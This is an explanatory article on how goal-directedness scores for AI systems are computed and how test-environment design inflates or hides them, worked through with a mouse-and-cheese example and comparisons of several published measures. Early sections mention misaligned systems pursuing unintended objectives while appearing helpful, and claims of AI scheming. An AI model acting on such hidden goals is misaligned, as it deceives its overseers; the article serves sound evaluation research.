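# How environment design inflates or hides apparent goal-directedness in evaluations

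## What is a goal-directedness score, and why would the environment matter?

A goal-directedness score measures how much a system's behaviour looks like the pursuit of a goal. The system might be a mouse, a thermostat, or a language model agent, which takes actions on a computer as well as answering questions. An evaluator puts the system in a test environment, records what it does, and compares that with either random behaviour or the best possible behaviour in that environment. Both depend on the environment. If the evaluator adds a door to a room, random behaviour changes and the best possible behaviour may change too, so the score can change even though the system is the same.

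### Why evaluators want to know

Interest in measuring goal-directedness comes mostly from AI safety. Developers train a system towards certain objectives, but they cannot look up which objectives it ended up with. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of the evidence that people could lose control of AI systems, defines a misaligned system as one that pursues unintended objectives. Anyone who calls a system misaligned in this sense is also claiming that it pursues objectives, and should have evidence for that claim.

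A system may do its job well even if it has some other aim, because being helpful serves that aim. For this reason, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) treats success at a task as weaker evidence of alignment as systems become more capable. The paper also cautions that claims of deliberate scheming by an AI system are hard to interpret without clear hypotheses and controls. An evaluator can therefore miss a goal that is there or see one in behaviour that has a more ordinary explanation.

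### Goals as a way of predicting

The behavioural scores start from the intentional stance, a strategy for predicting behaviour that the philosopher Daniel Dennett described in *True Believers* (1981). The observer treats a thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. For Dennett, if this strategy yields many reliable predictions of a thing's behaviour, the thing really does have beliefs and desires, "whatever its innards", as he put it in *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988).

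This seems far too easy to satisfy, as Dennett himself pointed out using the lectern in his lecture room. Suppose the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. Dennett replies that this belief and desire add no predictive power, because everyone already knew the lectern would do nothing and he had chosen them to fit. Attributing a goal is justified only if it helps an observer predict something they could not have predicted as well without it.

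He contrasts the lectern with a chess player. A typical chess position allows very many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen are worth considering, so an observer who assumes that the player wants to win can rule out most of the options in advance. The lectern and the chess player are very different systems, but they also differ in how many things they could have done. Assuming a goal helps more with prediction when there are more alternatives to rule out. The number of alternatives depends on the situation, which creates a problem for goal-directedness scores.

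*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's comparison into a calculation. It describes a system both as a device that maps inputs to outputs and as an agent that optimises some function, then uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given evidence, to calculate how probable each description is from the system's behaviour. In one of the paper's informal examples, Newtonian physics directly predicts the curved path of a thrown stone, whereas "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain the shape of the curve. In another, the part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves is simpler to describe as an agent, because "it wants to win" is short and the mechanical description is a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights.

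### A mouse, a corridor and some cheese

A mouse sits in the middle of a short corridor. A block of cheese lies at the left or right end with equal probability, and the mouse can tell which. It moves once, left or right, and either gets the cheese or doesn't. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to introduce its score, and the example is enough to introduce the vocabulary too.

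A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment, such as "mouse in the middle, cheese on the left". The *actions* are what the mouse can do in that state, here moving left or right. A *transition* is the step from one state to the next, and it may involve chance. For example, a slippery floor could carry the mouse the wrong way one time in ten. A *reward* is a number attached to what happens, say +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The *utility* of a whole run is the sum of its rewards, so in a run with only one move, the utility equals the reward.

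A *policy* is the rule the mouse uses to pick an action in each state, and it too may involve chance. For example, the policy "Go towards the cheese with probability 0.8" has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6.

States, actions, transitions and rewards together form a *Markov decision process*, or MDP, provided that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the mouse got there. The *environment* consists of the states, actions and transitions, as the evaluator has set them up. When the aim is to measure goal-directedness, the reward is only the evaluator's guess at what the mouse is after, and the guess may be wrong if, for example, the mouse doesn't want cheese.

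*Entropy* measures how unpredictable an outcome is. For outcomes with probabilities p, it is −Σ p ln p. Using the natural logarithm gives entropy in nats, each about 1.44 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A fair four-sided die has ln 4, or 1.39 nats, which is twice as much because it takes two coin tosses to pick one of four faces. Weighting the coin to land heads 80 per cent of the time lowers its entropy to 0.50 nats, and a coin with two heads has zero entropy.

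The mouse that goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8 is like that weighted coin. To an observer who knows where the cheese is, its choice has an entropy of 0.50 nats, which is 0.19 less than that of a mouse moving at random. If the mouse always goes towards the cheese, its choice has zero entropy, and the difference is 0.69 nats. This is the largest difference possible in the corridor, because a choice between two moves has at most 0.69 nats of entropy. With four moves, the maximum is 1.39.

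Goal-directedness scores are of two kinds. Entropy-based scores measure how much better a goal predicts the system's actions than random choice does. MacDermott and colleagues' maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is an entropy-based score. Optimality-based scores measure either how close the system's actions or results come to the best possible for a goal, or how many goals its policy is optimal for.

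### The same mouse at a junction

Suppose the corridor is replaced by a junction with sixteen arms and the cheese is at the end of one of them. The mouse again walks straight to it. A mouse with no interest in cheese would find it half the time in the corridor, but only one time in sixteen at the junction. One success in the corridor is therefore weak evidence that the mouse is seeking the cheese, while one at the junction is much stronger evidence, even if the mouse itself hasn't changed.

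MacDermott and colleagues accept this about their own score, MEG. They interpret it as an amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one, and note that a larger decision problem gives more opportunity to see such evidence. They add that a lack of evidence does not necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness. On this interpretation, the score was right to rise at the junction, because the junction supplied more evidence. The score becomes misleading when someone treats it as a property of the mouse and ranks a mouse tested in a corridor below another tested at a junction.

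Some environments provide no evidence of whether an agent is goal-directed. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) replace the cheese with a black hole, so that the mouse ends up in the same place whichever way it goes. A mouse seeking the black hole and a mouse moving at random would do equally well, so an evaluator could not tell them apart by their success. Rajcic and Søgaard use cases like this to argue that a measure must separate being directed towards a goal from having the capacity to reach it. That capacity depends partly on the animal and partly on where the evaluator has put it.

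### What "inflate" and "hide" mean

Inflating a score means raising it by changing the environment while the feature of the system that the evaluator cares about stays the same. Hiding goal-directedness means lowering the score in the same way. A policy for the corridor covers only two of the junction's sixteen arms, so the evaluator has to state what stays the same between the two environments. The candidates include the error rate, the rationality parameter and the algorithm, and they give different results for the mouse that is right 80 per cent of the time.

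Suppose first that the error rate carries over. At the junction, the mouse still picks the correct arm eight times in ten and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other fifteen. Orseau and colleagues model imperfect agents this way, with a fixed chance of taking a best action and an even spread over the rest. The entropy of the mouse's choice is now 1.73 nats below that of a uniformly random choice, compared with 0.19 in the corridor. For a mouse this simple, that difference is its MEG score, so by this standard the junction has inflated the score about ninefold.

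Even "error rate" needs a precise definition. In the more usual version of the model, the agent acts at random a fixed share of the time, and a random pick may happen to be the best action. A mouse that picks at random on 40 per cent of its moves is right 80 per cent of the time in the corridor, where a random pick is more likely to be right, and 62.5 per cent of the time at the junction.

Adding arms lowers the score instead of raising it if the mouse's rationality parameter, usually written β, stays fixed. MacDermott and colleagues compare a system with *soft-optimal* policies, which favour better actions to a degree set by β and are otherwise as random as possible. At β = 0 the choice is entirely random. With rewards of +1 and −1, the mouse in the corridor has a β of ln 2, which makes it four times as likely to take the arm with the cheese as any particular arm without. At the junction,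 the same β gives the cheese arm a weight of 4 and each of the fifteen wrong arms a weight of 1, so the mouse finds the cheese 4 times in 19, or 21 per cent of the time. That is still well above the one in sixteen expected by chance, but the entropy shortfall is only 0.12 nats, less than in the corridor, so the extra arms hide some of the mouse's goal-directedness.

Which model is better depends on why the mouse makes mistakes. If it knows the right way but sometimes slips, the number of arms should make little difference, and a fixed error rate is reasonable. If it misjudges how good each arm is, every extra arm adds another chance of error, and a fixed β is more accurate. The corridor score of 0.19 is equally consistent with both explanations.

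When an evaluator moves a real AI system from one test to another, though, the algorithm normally stays the same, while the error rate and β can change. Imagine a mouse that sniffs two arms and takes the one that smells more of cheese. In the corridor it is never wrong. At the junction, if it picks its two arms at random, they include the right one only one time in eight, so its success rate drops from 100 to 12.5 per cent and its entropy shortfall from 0.69 nats to 0.03, even though it follows the same rule and is just as keen on cheese. A second mouse, which sniffs every arm before it moves, is never wrong in either place, and its shortfall rises from 0.69 to 2.77 nats. An evaluator who tested both mice only in the corridor would give them the same score.

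## How do the main scores turn behaviour into a number?

The mouse that goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8 scores 0.19 nats on MEG. On other scores it gets 80 per cent, 0.4 points of reward, and a 65 per cent probability of being an agent. The numbers differ because each score compares the mouse with something different, such as a random mouse, a set of reflexes or a perfect mouse.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

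Predicting an agent's actions requires knowing how well it pursues its goal, as well as what the goal is. MacDermott and colleagues therefore use a separate prediction in MEG for each expected utility that some policy could attain in the environment. For the mouse, these are all the numbers from −1 to 1. Each prediction is the policy with the highest entropy at that expected utility, which is the one that acts as randomly as possible while still doing exactly that well. Choosing this policy assumes nothing about the agent except its goal and its level of success.

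The score is the accuracy of the best prediction in this set, minus the accuracy of a uniformly random guess:

MEG(π) = max over π′ of the average of Σ [ln π′(a | s) − ln(1/n)]

π is the system's actual policy, π′ is a policy from the set, and π′(a | s) is the probability that π′ gives to action a in state s. There are n available actions, and the sum covers every decision in a run. The average is over the states and actions that occur when the system is acting.

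In a Markov decision process, each attainable utility has exactly one maximum entropy policy, and it is a soft-optimal policy:

πβ(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the actions available in that state. In the corridor, the agent makes only one move, so Q is +1 for going towards the cheese and −1 for going away from it. The evaluator can search the whole set by varying only β.

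At β = 0, the soft-optimal policy gives each direction a probability of 0.5, so the average log probability of the mouse's moves is ln 0.5 = −0.69. At β = ln 3, the policy gives moves towards the cheese a probability of 0.9. The average is then 0.8 × ln 0.9 + 0.2 × ln 0.1 = −0.54, which is better than guessing, but 0.9 overestimates the mouse's actual rate of 0.8. The best value is β = ln 2, where the predicted probability is 0.8 and the average is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Subtracting the baseline gives a score of −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19 nats. For a mouse that always moves towards the cheese, the best β is infinite, the prediction is perfect and the score is 0.69 nats.

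If a run has several moves, Q must take later moves into account. The algorithm works backwards from the last move, where Q is just the expected reward. At each earlier move, it adds the expected reward to the average value of the states that might come next, using a soft version of value:

V(s) = (1/β) ln Σ exp(β Q(s, a))

When β is very large, V is close to the value of the best action. When β is smaller but positive, V also depends on how many good actions there are. A state with k equally good actions has a value (ln k)/β higher than a state with only one such action. The environment affects V both through the transitions, which determine which states might come next, and through the available actions, which determine which terms are in the sum.

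To find the best β, MacDermott and colleagues use gradient ascent, which changes β in small steps in whichever direction improves the prediction. The gradient is the system's expected utility minus that of the soft-optimal policy, so β rises when the mouse does better than the current soft-optimal policy and falls when it does worse. Accuracy is a concave function of β, so the search cannot get stuck on a lower peak. In the corridor, the gradient is 0.6 at β = 0 and falls to zero at β = ln 2, where the soft-optimal policy's expected utility equals the mouse's, 0.6.

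The gradient depends on the system only through its expected utility, and at β = 0 the prediction is no better than the baseline for any system. So within one Markov decision process, two systems with the same expected utility for a goal always have the same MEG for that goal, however differently they behave. The score equals the entropy of the uniformly random policy minus the entropy of the most random policy that does as well as the system.

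A mouse that always turns left is completely predictable, but it gets the cheese only half the time. A random mouse does equally well, so the left-turning mouse's MEG is zero. MEG depends on the system only through its expected utility, and the environment determines how many nats a given expected utility corresponds to.

Evaluators can calculate MEG without a written-out model of the environment, but they must be able to run other policies in it. They can estimate the system's side of the calculation from recorded runs. MacDermott and colleagues describe this estimate as unbiased, which is true for a fixed β but not when the evaluator fits β to the same runs. Suppose a mouse moves at random and the evaluator sees only one move. If the mouse goes towards the cheese, an infinite β predicts the move perfectly, and if it goes away, a β of minus infinity does. Either way the estimate is 0.69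 nats, although the true score is zero. After ten moves the estimate is still about 0.05 nats too high on average, so short tests slightly inflate MEG even when they are otherwise sound.

### What changes MEG and what doesn't

Adding a constant to the utility, or multiplying it by any constant except zero, leaves MEG unchanged, because the best β adjusts to compensate. MacDermott and colleagues show that if β were fixed at 1, doubling the rewards would make a mouse look more goal-directed although its behaviour was the same. For a mouse that never misses, the average log probability would rise from −0.13 with rewards of +1 and −1 to −0.018 with rewards of +2 and −2.

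The constant can also be negative, which turns a goal into its opposite. A mouse that goes away from the cheese 80 per cent of the time therefore also scores 0.19, with a β of −ln 2. MacDermott and colleagues point out that this fits the idea of measuring how unlikely the mouse's performance is to be an accident, since consistently missing the cheese is as unlikely to be accidental as consistently finding it. That is reasonable for a measure of evidence, but an evaluator who gets a high score for the goal a system's developers intended still can't tell whether the system is pursuing that goal or working against it. MacDermott and colleagues mention a simple remedy, making the score negative for any policy that does worse than random, but they don't adopt it.

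MEG lies between zero and the sum of ln n over all the decisions in a run. A policy reaches the upper limit if it is the only optimal policy or the only worst one. Since MEG is a sum, it grows with the length of the test. Over ten separate trips through the corridor, the mouse that is right 80 per cent of the time scores 1.93 nats, although it is no better at finding cheese than on one trip. An evaluator could divide by the number of decisions, but this step isn't part of MEG's definition.

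If nothing the system does can affect the utility, MEG is zero. Every policy then has the same expected utility, so the only maximum entropy policy is the uniformly random one, which is also the baseline. For example, MEG is zero for the mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes.

Evaluators often don't know which goal to test for. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender suspected of trying to influence users' preferences in some unknown way. For a set of possible utility functions, they define MEG as the highest score that any function in the set gives. In another version, the evaluator names *target variables*, the features of the world that the system's goal might depend on, and takes the highest score over all utility functions of those features. If the only target variable is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three functions: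 one that favours getting it, one that favours missing it, and one that is indifferent.

In larger environments, a neural network represents the utility function and is adjusted together with β. This search may miss the best function, so it gives only a lower bound on the score.

Choosing the target variables badly can make the score meaningless. If the system's own actions are the target, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would not be very insightful. For systems that take instructions, the target variables have to include the instruction as well as the outcome. Otherwise, a system that reliably does what it is told will look as if it has no consistent goal.

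However, evaluators do not have to follow a system's effects indefinitely. If a system can influence a distant target only through certain nearer variables, its MEG for those variables is at least as high as for the target. A system working towards an outcome next week will therefore already look goal-directed tomorrow, provided the evaluator measures all of tomorrow's variables through which it can affect that outcome.

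### Agents and devices

A random policy is a weak rival. Plenty of systems that nobody would credit with goals, such as a toy car that turns whenever it hits a wall, are much more predictable than random choice. Orseau and colleagues therefore compare goal-seekers with devices of this kind, and give the two explanations equal probability at the start. Once the observer has seen some behaviour, the probability of an agent is

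P(agent) = L(agents) / [L(agents) + L(devices)]

where L(agents) is the probability of the observed actions averaged over a list of goal-seekers, and L(devices) is the corresponding average over a list of devices.

Each goal-seeker has a goal and a fixed error rate ε. Since the evaluator doesn't know ε, Orseau and colleagues average over all values from 0 to 1. If the system took T actions, of which T⁺ were optimal for the goal, the average is

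∏(1/m) × ∏(1/(n − m)) × 1/[(T + 1) × C(T, T⁺)]

Here m is the number of optimal actions out of the n available at a given step. The first product covers the steps at which the system took an optimal action, and the second covers the rest. C(T, T⁺) is the number of ways to choose T⁺ steps out of T. The evaluator must work out the best policy for every goal on the list to count the optimal actions, so this score depends on the transitions as well as on n and m.

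The devices in the paper's experiments move around a grid and respond to their last action and the kind of cell in front of them. There are four actions and six kinds of cell, so these combine into 24 contexts. The method learns a response to each context from the observed behaviour. It gives each action a probability of a quarter the first time a context occurs, then raises the probability of actions the system has already taken in that context. A system that repeats the same action in a given context is therefore easy to describe as a device.

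The same calculation works for the mouse. Suppose it makes ten trips, five with the cheese on the left and five with it on the right, and goes the wrong way once in each set of five. There are two actions and one of them is optimal, so both products equal 1, and the probability of this behaviour under the goal-seeker is 1/(11 × 45), or 1/495. The device has to learn separate responses to "cheese on the left" and "cheese on the right", so the probability under the device is 1/30 for each side and 1/900 for both. P(agent) is then 0.65.

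After a hundred trips with the same proportion of mistakes, P(agent) would be 0.84, while the mouse's MEG per trip would still be 0.19. P(agent) measures how confident the observer should be, so it changes as observations accumulate even if the system's behaviour stays the same. Two P(agent) values are comparable only if they are based on similar amounts of data.

The average includes error rates up to 1, so the list contains goal-seekers that are nearly always wrong. A mouse that went the wrong way eight times out of ten would also have a probability of 1/495. Like MEG, this method therefore cannot distinguish seeking cheese from avoiding it in the corridor. With more than two actions, the two cases get different probabilities because the method spreads the wrong moves over several alternatives.

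In the paper's tests, the grid contains four coloured balloons, each a possible goal. Orseau and colleagues report negative log probabilities in nats, so a lower score means a better explanation. When the system went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent explanation scored 11.3 and the device explanation 18.2, which puts the probability that the system is a device at about one in a thousand. When the system ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation scored better, at 18.0 against 37.5. A system that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 were enough, still counted as an agent.

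The result can also depend on which goal-seeking agents are on the list. One system headed for the magenta balloon and then changed course for the green one. With agents that always keep the same goal, the agents scored 92.1 and the devices 64.5, so the system looked like a device. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals, the agents' score fell to 30.3 and the system looked like an agent.

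The method handles random behaviour poorly. When the system moved at random for 100 steps, the devices scored 141.6 and the agents 144.1, so P(agent) was 0.08. A uniform guess among four moves would have scored 138.6, which is better than either, but it wasn't one of the two candidates. A random system therefore has no fixed score under this method, because the result depends on which of two poor explanations happens to fit slightly better.

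### Random rewards and random policies

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, take an approach that doesn't require the evaluator to name a goal. They compare two ways of producing a policy. One is to pick an action at random for each state. The other is to draw random rewards between −1 and 1 for the states or transitions and then work out the optimal policy for those rewards. The score is the ratio

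G(π) = P(π | random rewards) / P(π | random policy)

With n actions in each of S states, there are n^S deterministic policies, all equally likely under random choice. G is therefore n^S times the share of reward functions for which the policy is optimal, and a score of 1 is neutral.

In a simple example, a system can move between two rooms. At each step it can stay or switch, and its reward depends on which room it is in afterwards. There are four policies. If the left room has the higher reward, the optimal policy is to stay in the left room and leave the right one, and the reverse if the right room does. Each of these two policies is optimal for half of all reward functions, so each has a G of 4 × ½ = 2. The other two policies, always staying and always switching, are optimal only when the rewards are exactly equal, so both have a G of 0.

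The average G over the four policies is 1. The average is 1 in every environment because the probabilities under random rewards must add up to 1. A policy can therefore score above 1 only if others score below 1, so G ranks policies within an environment rather than measuring them on a scale common to all environments.

In the corridor, all four deterministic policies have a G of exactly 1, because random rewards are as likely to favour going left as going right wherever the cheese is. The policy of always going to the cheese therefore has the same G as the others, although it has the highest possible MEG. The two scores differ because MEG uses a goal that the evaluator supplies. Without one, a single move gives no reason to think that the mouse has a goal, since every pattern of moves is best for some reward function and no pattern is best for more of them than any other.

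Going through every reward function in a large environment is impractical, so Xu and Rivera estimate G with a classifier. They generate one set of policies from random rewards and an equally large set at random, and train the classifier to tell them apart. If it gives a probability p that a policy came from random rewards, Bayes' rule gives G = p/(1 − p). A probability of 0.5 gives a G of 1, and 0.9 gives 9. When p is close to 1, tiny errors in p change G greatly, since 0.99 gives 99 and 0.999 gives 999. To address this, Xu and Rivera suggest going from random policies to goal-directed ones in several smaller steps, estimating a ratio for each step and multiplying the ratios.

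The basic definition counts only exactly optimal policies, which would exclude almost any real system. Xu and Rivera address this by also drawing a tolerance at random and sampling policies whose expected reward is within that tolerance of the best.

Another difficulty is that a policy may be optimal only for reward functions too convoluted to count as goals. In the sparse-reward variant, Xu and Rivera assign random rewards to only some transitions and leave the others at zero. They expect this to favour policies that consider distant consequences, since an agent may have to go a long way to reach a reward. The evaluator can compare sparse rewards either with random policies or with the original dense rewards. The second comparison measures how sparse a policy's goals are, given that it is already somewhat coherent.

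Xu and Rivera tried this in randomly generated environments with ten states and four actions, where it was always possible to stay put. Optimal policies stayed in the same state indefinitely less often than random ones, and this was the best single feature for telling the two apart. But the classifiers failed to separate policies for sparse rewards from policies for dense ones. So there is some evidence that a classifier can estimate the basic ratio in small environments, but little that it can identify the far-sighted policies that the sparse variant is meant to find.

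Xu and Rivera describe their random policies as a rough approximation of Orseau and colleagues' devices. The approximation matters for systems with simple habits, because a habit that happens to be optimal for many reward functions gets a high G even if a reflex would explain it just as well.

### Direct comparison with the best policy

If the evaluator knows the goal and can work out the best policy, it is simplest to measure how far the system falls short of it. *Action accuracy* is the share of the system's actions that are optimal:

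accuracy = (1/T) × (number of steps at which the action was optimal)

The mouse in the corridor has an accuracy of 80 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a random mouse. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* uses this measure for a language model that moves through a grid with walls, one step at a time. A standard path-finding algorithm finds the optimal moves. In a grid, the accuracy of random moves depends on the layout. If the goal is up and to the right with no walls in the way, two of the four moves are optimal, so a random system is right half the time. It is right only a quarter of the time in a narrow passage, where one move is optimal.

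Accuracy ignores how a system divides its choices among the available actions. The same paper therefore also reports the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*, which measures the difference between two probability distributions, here the system's choice of action and the optimal policy's. For distributions P and Q with the average M = (P + Q)/2, it is

½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how much the distribution of a mouse's choices differs from that of a mouse that always goes the right way. It is zero if the distributions are the same and 0.69 nats if they don't overlap at all, so lower is better. A mouse that is right 80 per cent of the time has a divergence of 0.07, a random mouse has 0.22, and one that always goes the wrong way has 0.69.

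Where several actions are equally good, the paper's optimal policy chooses among them at random. An agent that always goes up before it goes right, in an open grid where both moves are optimal, has an accuracy of 100 per cent. But its divergence at each square where both moves are optimal is 0.22 nats, the same as that of the random mouse in the corridor. Open grids have many such squares, while a maze with only one route to the goal has none. The divergence can therefore make an agent that always chooses the same way between equally good moves look worse in the easier environment, even if it never makes a mistake.

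The evaluator also has to estimate the system's action probabilities. The paper does this by counting the moves the model made at each square over ten runs per grid. It doesn't use the probabilities the model itself assigns to its moves, because these are close to 1 once the model has finished reasoning. However, if the model visits a square only once, counting makes its policy there look deterministic. The paper then averages over all visited squares, giving a square visited once as much weight as one visited on every run.

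Accuracy and divergence don't measure how serious a mistake is, so a wrong turn that adds two steps counts as much as one that ends in a pit. *Regret* does measure this. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of how machines learn from reward, defines it as the expected return (total reward) of an optimal policy minus that of the policy under test. The mouse's regret is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and a random mouse's is 1.

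Regret is measured in units of reward, so doubling the rewards doubles the regret. The optimal policy in this definition also has access to the true environment, so a system that has to explore before it can act well will have some regret even if it explores as efficiently as possible.

*Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) calculates the shortfall for each action. An action has no loss if it is perfectly rational, meaning it leads to the highest true value attainable from that state. The policy's total is the sum of the expected losses over a run. An evaluator can use the individual losses to see whether a system made many small mistakes or one serious one, which a single regret figure would not show.

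Rescaling the return makes it independent of the size of the rewards. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) set random performance to 0 and the best performance possible with the system's capabilities to 1. If the mouse can find the cheese every time, it scores (0.6 − 0)/(1 − 0) = 0.6. A mouse that avoids the cheese gets a negative score, so the evaluator can tell whether a system is seeking the goal or avoiding it, which isn't possible with MEG.

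The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) uses a different scale, the *intention quotient*, which runs from 0 for a policy that avoids a goal as well as possible to 1 for a policy that achieves it as well as possible. The mouse scores 0.8, and a random mouse scores 0.5. The thesis also measures "agency", the difference between the highest and lowest possible probabilities of reaching the goal. Agency is 1 in the corridor with the cheese and 0 in the one with the black holes, where the quotient has no meaning because the best and worst policies do equally well. Reporting agency with the quotient shows how much room the environment left for the system to show a preference.

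The table gives each score's chance floor, its ceiling, and its value for the mouse that is right 80 per cent of the time. As before, n is the number of actions available at each decision.

| Score | What the evaluator needs to know | Floor (random policy) | Ceiling (perfect policy) | Unit | The mouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEG | A goal or a set of possible goals; how other policies do in the environment | 0 | Sum of ln n over all decisions, if only one policy is optimal | Nats | 0.19 |
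| Agents and devices | A list of goals with the optimal actions for each; a list of devices | Not fixed; 0.08 in the 100-step grid test | Up to 1, depending on the devices and the amount of data | Probability | 0.65 after ten trips |
| Xu-Rivera ratio | The transitions; a distribution of possible rewards | 1 on average | No single value; at most the number of deterministic policies | None (ratio) | Not defined, as the mouse's policy is random |
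| Action accuracy | The optimal actions in each state visited | Average share of actions that are optimal | 100% | Per cent | 80% |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence (lower is better) | The optimal policy; the system's action probabilities | Depends on n and on ties; 0.22 in the corridor | 0, or more if the system has habits where actions tie | Nats | 0.07 |
| Regret (lower is better) | The rewards; the best possible return | Best return minus random return; 1 in the corridor | 0 | Reward | 0.4 |
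| Rescaled return | The rewards; the random return; the best return for the system's capabilities | 0 | 1, if the system is capable of perfect play | None | 0.6 |
| Intention quotient | The highest and lowest probabilities of reaching the goal | Depends on the environment; 0.5 in the corridor | 1 | None | 0.8 |

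## Does a larger set of actions raise the score?

MEG can't exceed the sum of ln n over a run's decisions, where n is the number of actions available at each decision, so its maximum rises whenever an evaluator gives the system more actions. Whether a particular system scores higher depends on how well it copes with the extra actions and on whether they do anything that the old ones didn't.

### One decision with one right action

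Suppose the mouse has A actions, and only one of them gets the cheese. To keep the algebra short, let the cheese be worth 1 and everything else 0. Rescaling the utility changes β but not MEG, so the mouse that is right 80 per cent of the time now has a β of ln 4 instead of ln 2.

If the mouse takes the right action with probability p, the best-predicting soft-optimal policy does too, and it spreads the remaining 1 − p evenly over the A − 1 wrong actions. The average log probability of the mouse's move is then p ln p + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(A − 1)]. Subtracting the baseline, ln(1/A), gives

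MEG = ln A − H(p) − (1 − p) ln(A − 1)

where H(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p, or 0.50 nats at p = 0.8. With two actions the last term is zero and the score is 0.69 − 0.50 = 0.19 nats. With four it is 1.39 − 0.50 − 0.22 = 0.67, and with sixteen it is 2.77 − 0.50 − 0.54 = 1.73. Once A is large, each doubling of the number of actions adds about p ln 2 to the score, or 0.55 nats for this mouse.

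The same formula has a more useful form:

MEG = p ln(p/c) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − c)]

Here c is the chance floor, the success rate of a mouse that acts at random. If only one of the A actions is right, c = 1/A. If several are right, the formula for MEG still holds, and c is the share of actions that are right. So in a single decision with an all-or-nothing goal, the number of actions affects MEG only by changing how often a random mouse would succeed.

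MEG depends only on expected utility, so the mouse would still score 1.73 at the junction if all its wrong turns were into the same arm.

Extra actions lower the score of a mouse that always avoids the cheese. At p = 0 the formula reduces to ln[A/(A − 1)], which is 0.69 nats with two actions, 0.29 with four and 0.06 with sixteen. This mouse scores the same as one that always finds the cheese in the two-action corridor, but almost nothing at the sixteen-action junction, where a random mouse would also miss the cheese fifteen times out of sixteen. An evaluator who suspects a system of working against a goal would therefore do better with a test in which most actions achieve the goal.

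Dividing MEG by its ceiling does not make different environments comparable. For the mouse that is right 80 per cent of the time, the divided score is 0.28 with two actions, 0.48 with four and 0.62 with sixteen. The score rises because the entropy H(p) stays at 0.50 while the ceiling grows, so H(p) becomes a smaller share of the ceiling. The ratio rises slowly towards p (0.80), reaching 0.73 with a thousand actions and 0.76 with a million.

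### What to hold fixed

All of this assumes the mouse is still right 80 per cent of the time when it has more actions. The table compares that assumption with two others, giving values for 2, 4 and 16 actions in that order. The last column is the chance-corrected accuracy, (p − c)/(1 − c), which statisticians call Cohen's kappa. For this task, it equals Everitt and colleagues' rescaled return if the mouse can play perfectly.

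| What stays the same | Success rate (%) | MEG (nats) | MEG ÷ ceiling | Chance-corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An error rate of 20% | 80, 80, 80 | 0.19, 0.67, 1.73 | 0.28, 0.48, 0.62 | 0.60, 0.73, 0.79 |
| Acting at random on 40% of moves | 80, 70, 62.5 | 0.19, 0.45, 1.10 | 0.28, 0.32, 0.40 | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 |
| β = ln 4 | 80, 57, 21 | 0.19, 0.23, 0.12 | 0.28, 0.17, 0.04 | 0.60, 0.43, 0.16 |

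As the number of actions grows, chance-corrected accuracy stays constant only for the mouse that acts at random on a fixed share of its moves. MEG changes for all three mice. With β fixed, it rises slightly from two actions to four, then falls. The evaluator has to choose between these assumptions whatever arithmetic correction they use.

The evaluator can at least measure the mouse's success rate at the junction after adding the actions. To keep a MEG of 0.19 nats, the mouse must be right 54 per cent of the time with four actions and 26 per cent with sixteen. To keep a divided score of 0.28, it must be right 67 per cent of the time with four actions and 52 per cent with sixteen. If it is right 40 per cent of the time with sixteen actions, its MEG has gone up and its divided score has gone down.

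Multiple-choice tests give some idea of how language models respond to more options, because a researcher can add wrong answers to a question without changing anything else. *CLEAR* (2026) did this with medical questions. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 were right more than 90 per cent of the time when they chose between the right answer and one plausible wrong answer. Each additional wrong answer raised their error rate.

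*Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) compared models' accuracy on questions with five and eleven options. On a set of school maths problems, GPT-4o's accuracy differed by two percentage points or less. With a fixed β, the difference should be larger, since a model that is right 95 per cent of the time with five options should be right 88 per cent of the time with eleven. On a set of simple reasoning questions, however, accuracy differed significantly for every model, and by 3 to 8 points for GPT-4o. Whether a fixed β is the better assumption apparently depends on the task as well as the model.

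The effect of a larger set of actions also depends on training. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on questions with between two and ten options, then varied the number of options at test time. The models did best when the training and test numbers matched, and got steadily worse as the numbers moved apart, probably because training had fitted them to a particular number of choices. Changing the number of actions in an evaluation may therefore lower a system's success because the new number differs from what it was trained on, which has little to do with its goals.

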